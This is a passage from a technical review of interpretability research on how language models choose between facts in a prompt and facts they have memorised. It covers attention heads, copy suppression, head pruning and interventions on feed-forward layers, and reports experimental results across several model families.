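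Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to track both answers through GPT-2. In the early layers, the memory answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone") and the context answer scored highest at "Google". The first FFN roughly doubled the memory answer's average score at the subject, from 0.38 to 0.74 in the first sentence and from 0.90 to 1.93 in the second. At the last position, both answers' scores rose from below 1 to about 15 by the final layer, and the context answer began to score higher after the fifth layer.

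Only attention can have brought "Google" to the last position, but "Apple" could have arrived the same way or been recalled there by an FFN. Ortu and colleagues therefore measured how much each attention block (all the heads of one layer together) and each FFN added to $\Delta$ at that position. The attention blocks contributed more than the FFNs in almost every layer, and the early layers contributed almost nothing. On average, GPT-2's later FFNs shifted $\Delta$ slightly towards the context answer. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the FFNs in the last layers shifted it increasingly towards the memory answer, as the two-part account predicts.

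A few heads accounted for most of the attention blocks' effect. Two heads supplied 65% of layer 9's contribution towards the context answer. Only two heads in GPT-2 contributed strongly towards the memory answer: head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), with 33% of the total contribution towards that answer, and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), with 37%.

These two heads attended mainly to "Google", whereas a head that retrieved "Apple" from memory would be expected to attend to "iPhone". They lowered the score of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. They did not particularly raise the score of "Apple", so they favour the memory answer only by suppressing "Google".

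Removing both heads cut GPT-2's memory answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues also strengthened them, by multiplying a single attention weight in each, the one from the last position $N$ to the position $a$ of "Google". This adds

$$(\alpha - 1)\, A_{Na}\, x_a W_{OV}$$

to the head's output. At $\alpha = 5$, the head adds four more copies of whatever it normally writes after reading "Google". Memory answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%.

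Yu and colleagues had achieved an increase of only seven points. Ortu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including their wider range of topics, the form of their prompts and the narrower change they made. In addition, suppressing "Google" produces "Apple" only if other components have already made "Apple" the next most likely word. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and found that memory answers first rose with $\alpha$, then fell as the model increasingly gave neither answer.

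Models also gave the memory answer more often when the false answer was closer in meaning to the true one. Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten groups by this similarity, which they measured with standard word vectors. Pythia-6.9B gave the memory answer almost 45% of the time when the two answers were very similar. A dataset that always uses false answers close in meaning to the true ones will therefore produce more apparent failures to use the context.

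### What L10H7 does in ordinary text

A general tendency to limit repetition can explain the behaviour of these two heads without involving facts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of GPT-2 predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

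McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head's query-key weights favour that token over all others. L10H7 therefore does the opposite of a copying head, and the model's own prediction determines which tokens it attends to.

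To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything else it does and compared the result with removing it entirely:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}.$$

Each $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the text, that measures how far the altered model's next-word probabilities are from the normal ones. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

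In the Poland prompt, a head like this would lower the score of "London" because earlier layers predict it and it occurs in the text, without using any information about Poland. It would lower "Warsaw" in the same way if the document said "Warsaw", and Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening such heads can suppress correct answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a copy-suppression head could similarly lower the score of a new chief executive's name when a correct announcement gives it. The model could then answer with the old name even though the signal from memory had not increased.

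The memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b may be a copy-suppression head, since reversing it made the model repeat the prompt. McDougall and colleagues saw only weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, so this is uncertain.

Copy suppression can also make ablation understate a context head's importance. Suppose a context head contributes +2 to $\Delta$ and a suppression head responds with −0.5. With the context head removed, the suppression head has less to suppress and may contribute only −0.1, so $\Delta$ falls by 1.6 instead of 2.

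McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on sentences where GPT-2 has to complete "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with the name of the other person mentioned. When they removed the three heads that copy the name, later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of that compensation by suppressing the name less. These two heads can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is removed, L11H10 often suppresses more.

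### Tracing the conflict through GPT-2 XL

Ortu and colleagues showed that a head can favour the memory answer without carrying any memory. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, by Jin, Cao and colleagues, gives better evidence that other heads do carry memory. They used the capitals prompts, starting with GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 25 heads) and GPT-J.

First they zeroed the output of FFNs or attention blocks, across five neighbouring layers and one part of the prompt at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the model's answer. Zeroing early FFNs had a large effect, but zeroing late FFNs had little or no effect, whether the model was answering from memory or from the context. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, at the last position.

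They also repeated Geva and colleagues' count of how often the top word in a block's output was the model's eventual answer. This happened far more often in attention blocks than in FFNs, mostly in the second half of the network.

Next, Jin and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. In terms of the Poland example, the last position first receives information about the relation ("capital") from the question, then about the country. In the middle and late layers, it receives information from the first sentence. When the model was going to answer "Warsaw", blocking attention to "London" made "Warsaw" more likely, while blocking attention to "Poland" in the same sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore supplies both answers, "London" as a word to copy and "Warsaw" through its association with "Poland". Some of the information for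 the memory answer also came from "Poland" in the question.

When the prompt contained a true sentence as well as the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the memory answer 97.6% of the time, but it now mostly copied the word from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the country.

Finally, Jin and colleagues estimated how much each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads mattered for each answer, and took the top 5% for memory and the top 5% for context. The memory heads' outputs had the memory answer as their top word far more often than the context answer, and the context heads showed the opposite pattern. The memory heads therefore do bring the memorised capital to the last position, since a pure copy-suppression head would lower the score of "London" without making "Warsaw" the top word in its output.

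### Pruning heads in eight models

Jin and colleagues then tried to control the answer by removing heads, with a method they call PH3. It scores heads by path patching, a version of activation patching that changes one head and holds the others fixed. They ran the model on the normal prompt and saved the output of every head. They ran it again with a placeholder instead of the false city. Then they repeated the normal run with all heads fixed at their saved outputs, except for one head $h$, which they gave its output from the placeholder run. The score is the resulting change in the gap between the two answers:

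$$S_c(h) = \big[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\big]_{\text{normal}} - \big[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\big]_{h\ \text{replaced}}.$$

A head's score is positive if the word "London" in the context makes the head promote "London" as the answer, and negative if it makes the head suppress that answer. To increase context answers, Jin and colleagues set the heads with the lowest scores to zero, usually about 5% of all heads. To increase memory answers, they used a similar score, computed by blanking out the country instead.

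The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer on the capitals set. The last column is for the unmodified model when it was told to answer from the context and ignore its memory.

| Model | Memory answers, intact | Memory answers, pruned for memory | Context answers, intact | Context answers, pruned for context | Context answers, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 | 87.5 |
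| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 | 64.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5 | 95.0 | 59.5 | 97.0 | 81.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2 | 93.4 | 59.8 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3 | 90.2 | 46.6 | 81.7 | 63.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 76.1 | 93.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 | 96.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |

On average, pruning raised memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7% and context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Telling the models to use the context, without pruning, brought context answers to an average of 85.3% and beat pruning in three of the eight models. But telling them to use their memory made memory answers less common in all eight.

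Under this scoring rule, a head that fetches "Warsaw" from "Poland" should score near zero, because most of its input stays the same when a placeholder replaces "London", whereas a copy-suppression head should score well below zero. Pruning for context may therefore work mainly by removing heads that suppress "London", so its success is weaker evidence for memory-carrying heads than the method's name implies. The scores also include indirect effects, because path patching held only the other heads fixed. A head's score could come from changing what a later FFN does.

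Jin and colleagues chose the heads using questions about capitals, then pruned the same heads for questions about official languages, countries and continents. The results mostly moved in the intended direction but were less consistent. In GPT-2 XL, pruning to favour memory raised memory answers about continents from 41.5% to only 53.1%. In OPT-1.3B, pruning to favour context reduced context answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memory answers also fell, from 19.2% to 1.6%, so the memorisation ratio improved from 19% to under 4% even though more than half of the answers matched neither source.

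Jin and colleagues also ran a retrieval test on 1,000 Natural Questions items, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Pruning 3% of heads raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. The 6.2-point gain they report comes from combining pruning with the instruction, which gained 2.4 points by itself.

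Pruning heads chosen on one-sentence conflicts can therefore help with ordinary passages, at least in these older models. The test doesn't show how many of the corrected answers had involved a conflict with memory, since pruning might also help a model pick the relevant passage out of five. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether pruning harms the models' other abilities.

### What remains of the two-part account

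In these models, some heads carry the memory answer to the last position, and others, the suppression heads, lower the context answer without carrying any memory. The roles are therefore not strictly split between heads that bring in only the document and FFNs that bring in only memory, and neither account included suppression heads. Strengthening a head that favours memory made "Warsaw" or its equivalent more common, as the attention account predicts. But the largest increase came from strengthening suppression heads, so this result is weak evidence about where the memorised fact comes from. Jin and colleagues' blocking experiment and the top words of their memory heads are better evidence that recall passes through attention.

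Their FFN results are the most direct evidence against the two-part account. If late FFNs were the main source of "Warsaw", zeroing five of them in a row should have made that answer much less likely when the model was answering from memory, but the zeroing had little such effect. The test could still miss a signal spread over many late layers, or one that the remaining layers can replace. Late FFNs may also matter more in some models than in others, since they favoured the memory answer in Pythia-6.9B. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found something close to the original division in models that process both images and text, with attention favouring what the image shows and FFNs reinforcing the model's prior knowledge.

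FFNs are still a source of the memorised fact, since in GPT-2 the first FFN already strengthens the memory answer at the subject. But zeroing early FFNs damaged context answers as well as memory answers, so these layers do more than recall facts. The account's other claim, that copying heads can fail to deliver the document's answer, also remains possible, since context heads exist and weakening them shifts the answer towards memory.

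The two halves may also be connected. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that early attention to the context can switch off the FFNs that would otherwise recall facts about an entity named in the text. When the researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the context, the models shifted strongly towards memory. If this also happens in the Poland prompt, it can affect only the second "Poland", because the first comes before "London" and cannot attend to it. The first "Poland" would keep its association with Warsaw, which may be why Jin and colleagues found that the last position draws remembered information from that token. Writing the false sentence as "London is the capital of Poland" would let both "Poland" tokens attend to "London", so if this explanation is right, the models should answer "Warsaw" less often.

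## Whether head roles survive new models, prompts and passages

Yu, Ortu, Jin and their colleagues identified the heads using prompts that contain one false sentence and then ask for the same fact in similar words. A head that favours "Warsaw" in such a prompt might do so in general, or only with certain sentences in certain models. Four follow-up studies changed the model, the wording, the topic or the length of the false text. Many of the effects shrank, and some heads favoured the other answer instead.

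### A newer model, and a question instead of a repeated sentence

Dotsinski and colleagues first repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, keeping only facts that each model knew. They reproduced the main findings that attention mattered more than FFNs and that a few specialised heads accounted for most of attention's effect.

They then applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, where the heads were much less specialised. Only one head, L27H20 (head 20 in layer 27), stood out as favouring the context answer, while many heads each contributed a little towards the memory answer. Disabling L27H20 had only a mild effect, and so did multiplying by five the attention from the two strongest memory-favouring heads to the false word. Memory answers rose from 15% to 22% at most, whereas the same kind of strengthening had raised them to about 50% in GPT-2 and Pythia.

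Llama may spread the work over more heads, or the logit lens may have picked the wrong ones. Dotsinski and colleagues could not decide between these explanations, and they found that about half of each answer's final score appeared only in the last layer. Li and colleagues' results suggest that heads still strongly influence the answer in this model family. When they used PH3, the pruning method of Jin and colleagues, to remove at most 15 heads from the closely related Llama-3-8B, memory answers on one-sentence conflicts rose from 11.0% to 78.1%. PH3's scores include heads' effects through later layers, which measuring only direct contributions would miss.

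Rewording the prompt changed GPT-2's answers about as much as strengthening the two suppression heads did. The original prompts repeat the false sentence almost to its end, which encourages copying. Dotsinski and colleagues asked a question instead, as in "iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Counting only the two expected answers, GPT-2 gave the memory answer 49.8% of the time with questions and 5.0% with repeated sentences. Strengthening the two heads on the repeated sentences raised the share of memory answers to 46.1%. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of prompts contain partly different facts.

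Strengthening the same heads on the questions cut context answers from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329. But memory answers rose by only 593, from 2,158 to 2,751, and the other 1,403 replies matched neither source. The memorisation ratio rose to 94%, mostly because there were far fewer context answers. Heads that lower the score of "Google" without raising "Apple" would be expected to produce this result.

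Campregher and colleagues varied the sentence structure instead. In one version, both statements in the prompt had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", with the last word missing from the second. GPT-2 gave the memory answer for 45 of 10,000 prompts. When the first statement had this form and the second kept the original form, it gave the memory answer for 2,186. Strengthening the two heads fivefold raised these counts to 2,896 and 7,651. Strengthening the heads increased memory answers with every structure, but the size of the effect depended on how strongly the prompt encouraged copying to begin with.

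### Memory answers that the model could copy

More than half of the GPT-2 prompts are about vehicles or computers, and the correct answer to nearly all of these is the company that makes the product. The product's name often starts with the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found the correct answer inside the subject's name in 62.3% of the 10,000 prompts. In these cases, the model can produce the "memory" answer by copying it from the prompt. The intervention doesn't prevent this copying, because it changes only how strongly two heads respond to the false word.

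They therefore split the prompts by whether the name hinted at the answer by containing it. With the two heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the memory answer on 71% of prompts with a hint and 23% of those without. On the prompts without a hint, 45% of answers matched neither memory nor the context. The rise to about 50% that Ortu and colleagues reported for GPT-2 therefore overstates how much the intervention increased recall. Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints. Without them, strengthening its heads raised memory answers from about 30% to about 40%.

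Results by topic fit this explanation. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts into 26 topics and strengthened the same heads. Memory answers then outnumbered context answers only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. The leading heads were slightly different for topics such as entertainment and law.

Campregher and colleagues found sharper differences in Pythia-6.9B when they grouped prompts by the type of answer. Head L24H5 favoured the context answer when the answer was a place, but the memory answer when it was a language. Its contribution to $\Delta$ averaged only 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Ranking heads by their average would therefore dismiss this one as irrelevant, even though it has a large effect on many individual prompts. In GPT-2, the leading heads varied in strength, but none switched between favouring the context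 answer and favouring the memory answer.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

A head that suppresses "Google" after a false sentence might be detecting that the sentence is wrong, or it might suppress any word that the model is about to copy. Prompts with false statements cannot distinguish these explanations, because the copied word is always the false one.

Campregher and colleagues put a true statement in the prompt instead. In one of the original prompts, the first sentence gives Indonesian as the official language of Australia. The new version gives English, and the model again has to complete the second sentence. Strengthening a head that suppresses only falsehoods should now have little effect on the answer, whereas strengthening one that suppresses copying should make "English" less likely, even though both the prompt and the model's memory support it.

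Strengthening the heads made correct answers steadily rarer. GPT-2 answered correctly less than 90% of the time with the heads at five times their normal strength, and less than 70% at ten times. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten times, and its wrong answers were usually "the" or "also".

Such a large change is unlikely to have simply broken the model. Campregher and colleagues also strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2, using the false prompts, and the model mostly kept giving the context answer at up to ten times normal strength. The same control on the true prompts would have been more direct. The results agree with McDougall and colleagues' findings in ordinary text. In these two models, the heads that appear to favor the factual answer do not distinguish true statements from false ones.

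### From one sentence to a passage

In all the prompts so far, the false claim has no supporting text. Li and colleagues tested whether heads keep their roles when it does. Their dataset, which later studies call ParaConflict, contains 2,146 facts of six kinds: world capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Each fact comes in three conditions. The clean prompt contains only the beginning of the true sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is". The substitution conflict adds a complete false sentence before it, naming Beijing as the capital. The coherent conflict is a passage describing Beijing as the cultural and political heart of France, followed by a question and the beginning of an answer. GPT-4o wrote the passage templates, so passages about different countries are nearly identical apart from the names.

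Gemma-2b, the model that Li and colleagues studied most closely, gave the true answer to 78.1% of clean prompts, 11.3% of substitution conflicts and 0.2% of coherent conflicts. Using capitals that the model knew, they zeroed one attention block, one FFN or one whole layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of the memory answer. Removing almost any component lowered that probability on clean prompts and raised it on coherent conflicts. On substitution conflicts, removing some components raised it and removing others lowered it. Across the 26 layers, only six attention blocks and one FFN raised the probability in all three conditions when removed, and no whole layer did.

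Part of this pattern follows from the right answer's starting probability. On a clean prompt that probability is already high, so any damage tends to lower it. In a coherent conflict it starts at about 0.03, and damage that disrupts the dominant context answer can easily raise it. The counts alone therefore do not prove that most components change their function.

Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in substitution conflicts, and removed each one in coherent conflicts as well. The table shows the change in each answer's probability.

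| Head removed | Context answer, substitution | Memory answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent | Memory answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads, L9H3 and L13H5, reversed roles between the short prompts and the passages. Li and colleagues name each head after the answer that its removal helps, so they call all four "context heads" in substitution conflicts and say that these two become "memory heads" in the passages. Jin and colleagues instead named heads after the answer they support when intact, which swaps the labels but leaves the reversal unchanged. In those terms, all four heads supported the memory answer in the short prompts, and L9H3 and L13H5 supported the context answer in the passages.

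A head can switch between promoting the memorized answer and promoting the answer in the context without changing what it does. Suppose a head attends to the country's name and copies whatever earlier layers have stored there. In the short prompt, the token "France" mostly holds associations from training, so the head copies "Paris". In the passage, later mentions of France come after "Beijing" and can attend to it, so their vectors may also hold Beijing. The same head would then copy "Beijing". Li and colleagues did not test this explanation for L9H3 or L13H5, but they too conclude that a head's role depends on its input.

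They call this overlap of roles superposition, and show in a small mathematical model how a single head can acquire both. The model has two attention layers with one head each. The first head marks each token with the identity of the one before it, as in an induction circuit. The second attends both to the word it should copy, with score $s_c$, and to the subject of the fact, with score $s_m$. Its output weights write the copied word with strength $w_c$ and the memorised answer with strength $w_m$. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so the memory answer wins when

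$$e^{s_m} w_m > e^{s_c} w_c.$$

In this model, whether the second head acts as a context head or a memory head depends on which side of the inequality a prompt falls. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce such a head if the model is trained on both copying and recall. The proof simplifies the attention mechanism and assumes that the first layer has already learned its part, so it doesn't show how common these heads are in large models.

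### Running the model twice

Another problem was that removing more heads did not always have a larger effect. Li and colleagues ranked Gemma's heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memory answer in coherent conflicts, then removed several together. The probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten, even though removing each of the ten alone had raised it.

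The two-layer model shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives the copied answer, so both heads appear to support the context. Removing the first head removes the marks that the second uses to find the word to copy, and the second head then starts to write the memorised answer instead. If a researcher wants the memorised answer but also removes the second head, because it supported the context in the intact model, they delete that answer.

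Their remedy is JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first tests every head on four examples, scaling the head's output up or down in each of the three conditions. A head qualifies only if the change does not make the desired answer less likely in any condition. For each direction of scaling, JuICE keeps the best five heads in small models and the best ten in larger ones.

It then runs the model twice on each prompt. The first run is normal and saves the output $o_h^{(1)}$ of each chosen head. In the second run, JuICE adds a multiple of the saved output to the head's new one:

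$$o_h^{(2)} \leftarrow o_h^{(2)} + \beta\, o_h^{(1)}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to oppose, and Li and colleagues tune it on separate examples. Suppose the second head of the small model adds a "Beijing" signal in the first run but, after the change to the first head, adds a "Paris" signal in the second. With $\beta = -1$, JuICE subtracts the first run's "Beijing" signal and keeps the "Paris" signal, whereas scaling the head to zero in a single run would delete the "Paris" signal.

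The next table gives the percentage of correct memory answers, averaged over the six kinds of fact. All three methods chose their heads using only facts about capitals, with 200 examples for PH3 and four for the other two. The one-run version uses the same heads as JuICE but scales their current outputs.

| Model and conflict | Unmodified | PH3 | One run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, substitution | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
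| Gemma-2b, coherent | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, substitution | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, coherent | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, substitution | 11.0 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, coherent | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |

The facts can be recovered even when the unmodified model almost never states them. The table also shows that selecting heads for consistency can find some whose effects hold across topics and passage lengths. PH3's heads carried over less well. With them, Gemma answered 88.1% of questions about capitals correctly in coherent conflicts, but none about book authors. Its accuracy on clean prompts also fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, whereas with JuICE it was 79.1%.

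Retrieval needs the opposite change, making the model rely more on the document. Li and colleagues chose heads for their method, JuICE, on a task about completing proverbs in unusual ways, then tested them on NQ-Swap, the edited question-answering passages of Longpre and colleagues. JuICE raised the share of answers that matched the document from 38.7% to 58.4% in Gemma and from 18.5% to 35.3% in LLaMA3-8B. Context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the document and amplifies the difference, did almost as well in these two models without choosing any heads. It did much better than JuICE in three others, scoring 41.0% against 27.4% in Olmo-7b, 41.1% against 30.1% in Phi-2 and 37.0% against 13.0% in StableLM2. The evidence that heads have dependable roles is therefore stronger for resisting false text than for following a document.

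### Wording, filler and missing knowledge

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller varied the prompts much further in *Memory vs. Context?*, but did not intervene on heads. They extended ParaConflict's capitals to 47,299 prompts and tested 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. On samples of 2,000 prompts, they kept the false sentence fixed and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer 0% of the time with the usual question, but 95% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The same change raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 2.1% to 95.2%. The abstract reports a maximum wording effect of 80 percentage points, but the full results include an effect of 95 points.

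Literal copying does not explain the difference. The "Of course" version repeats the words that came before "London", so an induction head can find a match, while the question does not repeat them in the same order. Yet Qwen3-14B copied from the context when given the question and answered from memory when given the repetition. Even without "Of course", repeating the start of the sentence produced 71% memory answers. GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern in Dotsinski and colleagues' experiments, where it copied far more when the sentence was repeated. A head that matters for the choice between copying and recall under one wording may therefore matter much less under another, or in another model.

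Irrelevant text had similarly large effects. Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question, and context answers in Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the false sentence, leaving that sentence next to the question, the figure was 41%. If the model simply favored recent words, the second arrangement should have produced more context answers than the first. Outside the Pythia family, the irrelevant text often reduced context answers, by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in the base version of Ministral-3-3B.

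These results make the head reversals in Gemma harder to interpret. The coherent passages are also longer than the one-sentence prompts, mention the false answer several times, and add a question. The biology text shows that length alone can change the outcome. Repetition can too, since every Pythia model gave the context answer 85% to 97% of the time when the prompt stated the false sentence twice. L9H3 and L13H5 might have reversed because "Beijing" occurred more often, not because the passage supported it. A neutral passage with the same length and number of mentions would help separate these causes.

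Changing "is London" to "is not London" tested whether models process the claim or just pick up the word. Pythia-160m preferred the context answer in 96% of cases when the sentence asserted it and 97% when the sentence denied it. For Pythia-12b, the figure dropped from 51% to 9%. The smallest model was closer to repeating the word than following the context, so heads found in it may not do what a larger model needs to use a document.

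Some models appeared to follow the context only because they did not know the fact it contradicted. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters almost never gave the memory answer on book authors, but they also got 0% right when Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the authors without any false statement, so they had no memory answer to override. On capitals and official languages, models of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more, so the context did conflict with what they had learned. A head experiment on the book-author prompts would measure a gap between the word in the context and a name that the model could not have produced anyway.

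### The same heads after instruction tuning

Most of these experiments used base models, which are trained only to continue text. The models that people use have had further training to follow instructions. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on part of ParaConflict. In substitution conflicts, the base models gave the context's answer 65% to 87% of the time, while the tuned models did so only 22% to 37% of the time. With coherent passages, the tuned models still followed the context 88% to 99% of the time.

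The most influential heads mostly stayed the same after tuning. Pandere and colleagues scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift $\Delta$. After tuning, eight or nine of each base model's ten highest-scoring heads were still in the top ten for substitution conflicts, and eight to ten were for coherent conflicts. Only two or three heads per family switched between promoting the context answer and promoting the memorised one. Suppressing the top five context heads reduced the share of context answers by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models, while removing five random late heads had almost no effect.

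Heads can therefore keep their roles through further training even when the model's answers change greatly. Pandere and colleagues compared small base and tuned models, and about 60% to 70% of their prompts were about athletes' sports. They did not test whether a head's role differs between short conflicts and passages, so their results do not contradict the reversals that Li and colleagues found. Tuning does not always move models towards memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it did in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3, but mostly did the opposite in Qwen3.

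### What a head label means

To call $h$ a memory head is usually to say that its average contribution over some dataset $D$,

$$\bar{c}_h(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} c_h(x),$$

is negative, or that removing it makes the context answer more likely on average. Such a label describes the head together with the dataset. L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B would be a context head on a dataset about places, a memory head on one about languages, and neither on a mixture. L9H3 in Gemma changes label with the length and content of the false text. Without the dataset, the label gives little reason to expect the same effect on a retrieved document.

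Labels that describe an operation seem more reliable. "Copy suppression" describes what a head does with a word that the model is about to repeat, and researchers can check it in the head's weights as well as its outputs. It also correctly implies that strengthening the head would suppress true answers, which "memory head" does not. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads were largely the same across several datasets, while heads involved in learning a task from examples varied considerably. But a head's operation does not determine which answer the model gives, because an induction head supports whatever the text said earlier, and a head that reads from the country's name supports whatever earlier layers stored there.

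Ablation alone rarely shows which operation a head performs. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that models needed for arithmetic, comparisons and clock times. One head in a Qwen model seemed to carry the instruction to add times. Removing a set of five heads that included it damaged the answers, and restoring its normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of its share of the damage. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

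The equivalent test for a memory head would take the head's output from a prompt about Poland and insert it into a similar prompt about another country. If the head carries the memorised capital, this should make "Warsaw" more likely, and more so than inserting the head's output from a prompt about a third country. A head that only suppresses copying would fail this test, even if it produced many memory answers in the original experiment.

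## Feed-forward layers under constructed conflict

The experiments on attention heads do not settle the other half of the two-part account, which is that models ignore context because late feed-forward layers (FFNs) promote memorised facts too strongly. Researchers often assume this half is true because FFNs store facts. For example, Jeripity Venkata uses the account to explain an earlier finding that placing an unrelated passage before a question made six models disregard an answer they knew in over 60% of cases. But overactive FFNs should have made the models keep their memorised answers, not disregard them. A better test is to change what FFNs do during a conflict and see which answer the model gives.

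### What a suppression test has to show

If a model answers "Warsaw" to the Poland prompt because an FFN is overriding the document, suppressing that FFN should make "Warsaw" less likely and "London" more likely. Like the memorisation ratio, the logit difference $\Delta$ can't show this by itself, because it also improves when both answers become less likely and "Warsaw" drops more. A valid test therefore reports the two answers separately, along with the share of replies that match neither.

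Even a well-targeted intervention can produce replies that match neither answer. If it removes "Warsaw" and changes nothing else, the probabilities of the remaining words all rise by the same factor, and the model outputs whichever word ranked second. The test therefore works best on prompts where "London" ranked second.

The researcher also needs to suppress randomly chosen neurons or layers for comparison, since any large disturbance can change an answer. In Gemma, for instance, removing almost any component made the memory answer more likely in coherent conflicts. Another useful control is a document that correctly says "Warsaw". A model that has lost its memory of the fact can still copy the word, so if correct answers become rarer, the intervention has damaged more than recall.

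Passing all these checks would show that the model needs the layer to answer from memory, but not that the layer caused the failure. A model that has lost its record of Warsaw can't answer "Warsaw", even if the failure began elsewhere. To show that the layer was the cause, one would also have to find that it is more active when the model ignores a document than when it follows a similar one, and that reducing that extra activity changes the answer. ParamMute looks for such differences in naturally occurring failures, as do Sun and colleagues with their Parametric Knowledge Score.

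In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) argue that deep FFNs overwrite the document's answer. They applied the logit lens to 500 Natural Questions items with a conflict. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. In 128 of those 282, it lost first place only at the last layer. The correct answer is therefore often displaced in later layers, but FFNs may not be the cause, because attention heads also write to the residual stream in those layers, and copy-suppression heads would lower the answer's score in the same way.

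Their correction doesn't settle the matter either. It chooses a token $t$ that the document seems to support and finds every FFN whose output $m$ lowers that token's score. With $w_t$ as the token's unembedding vector, it then adds

$$-\alpha\,\frac{m \cdot w_t}{\lVert w_t \rVert^2}\, w_t$$

to the FFN's output. Since $m \cdot w_t$ is negative, this raises the score of $t$ for any positive $\alpha$, whatever caused the error. On NQ-Swap, the correction raised the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B from 60.7% to 79.3%. Context-aware decoding, which adjusts only the final predictions, reached 80.1%. In three other models Ma and colleagues did better than context-aware decoding, by 0.8 to 4.7 points. An intervention can evidently restore the document's answer without locating what suppressed it.

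### Removing FFNs where the model recalls the entity

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* comes closer to a valid test. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick studied models that process both text and images. In the main experiments, each model received a text document stating, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question that either named the entity or showed a picture of it. They kept only items where the model recognised the picture and recalled the true fact when given no conflicting document, which left more than 1,000 items per model.

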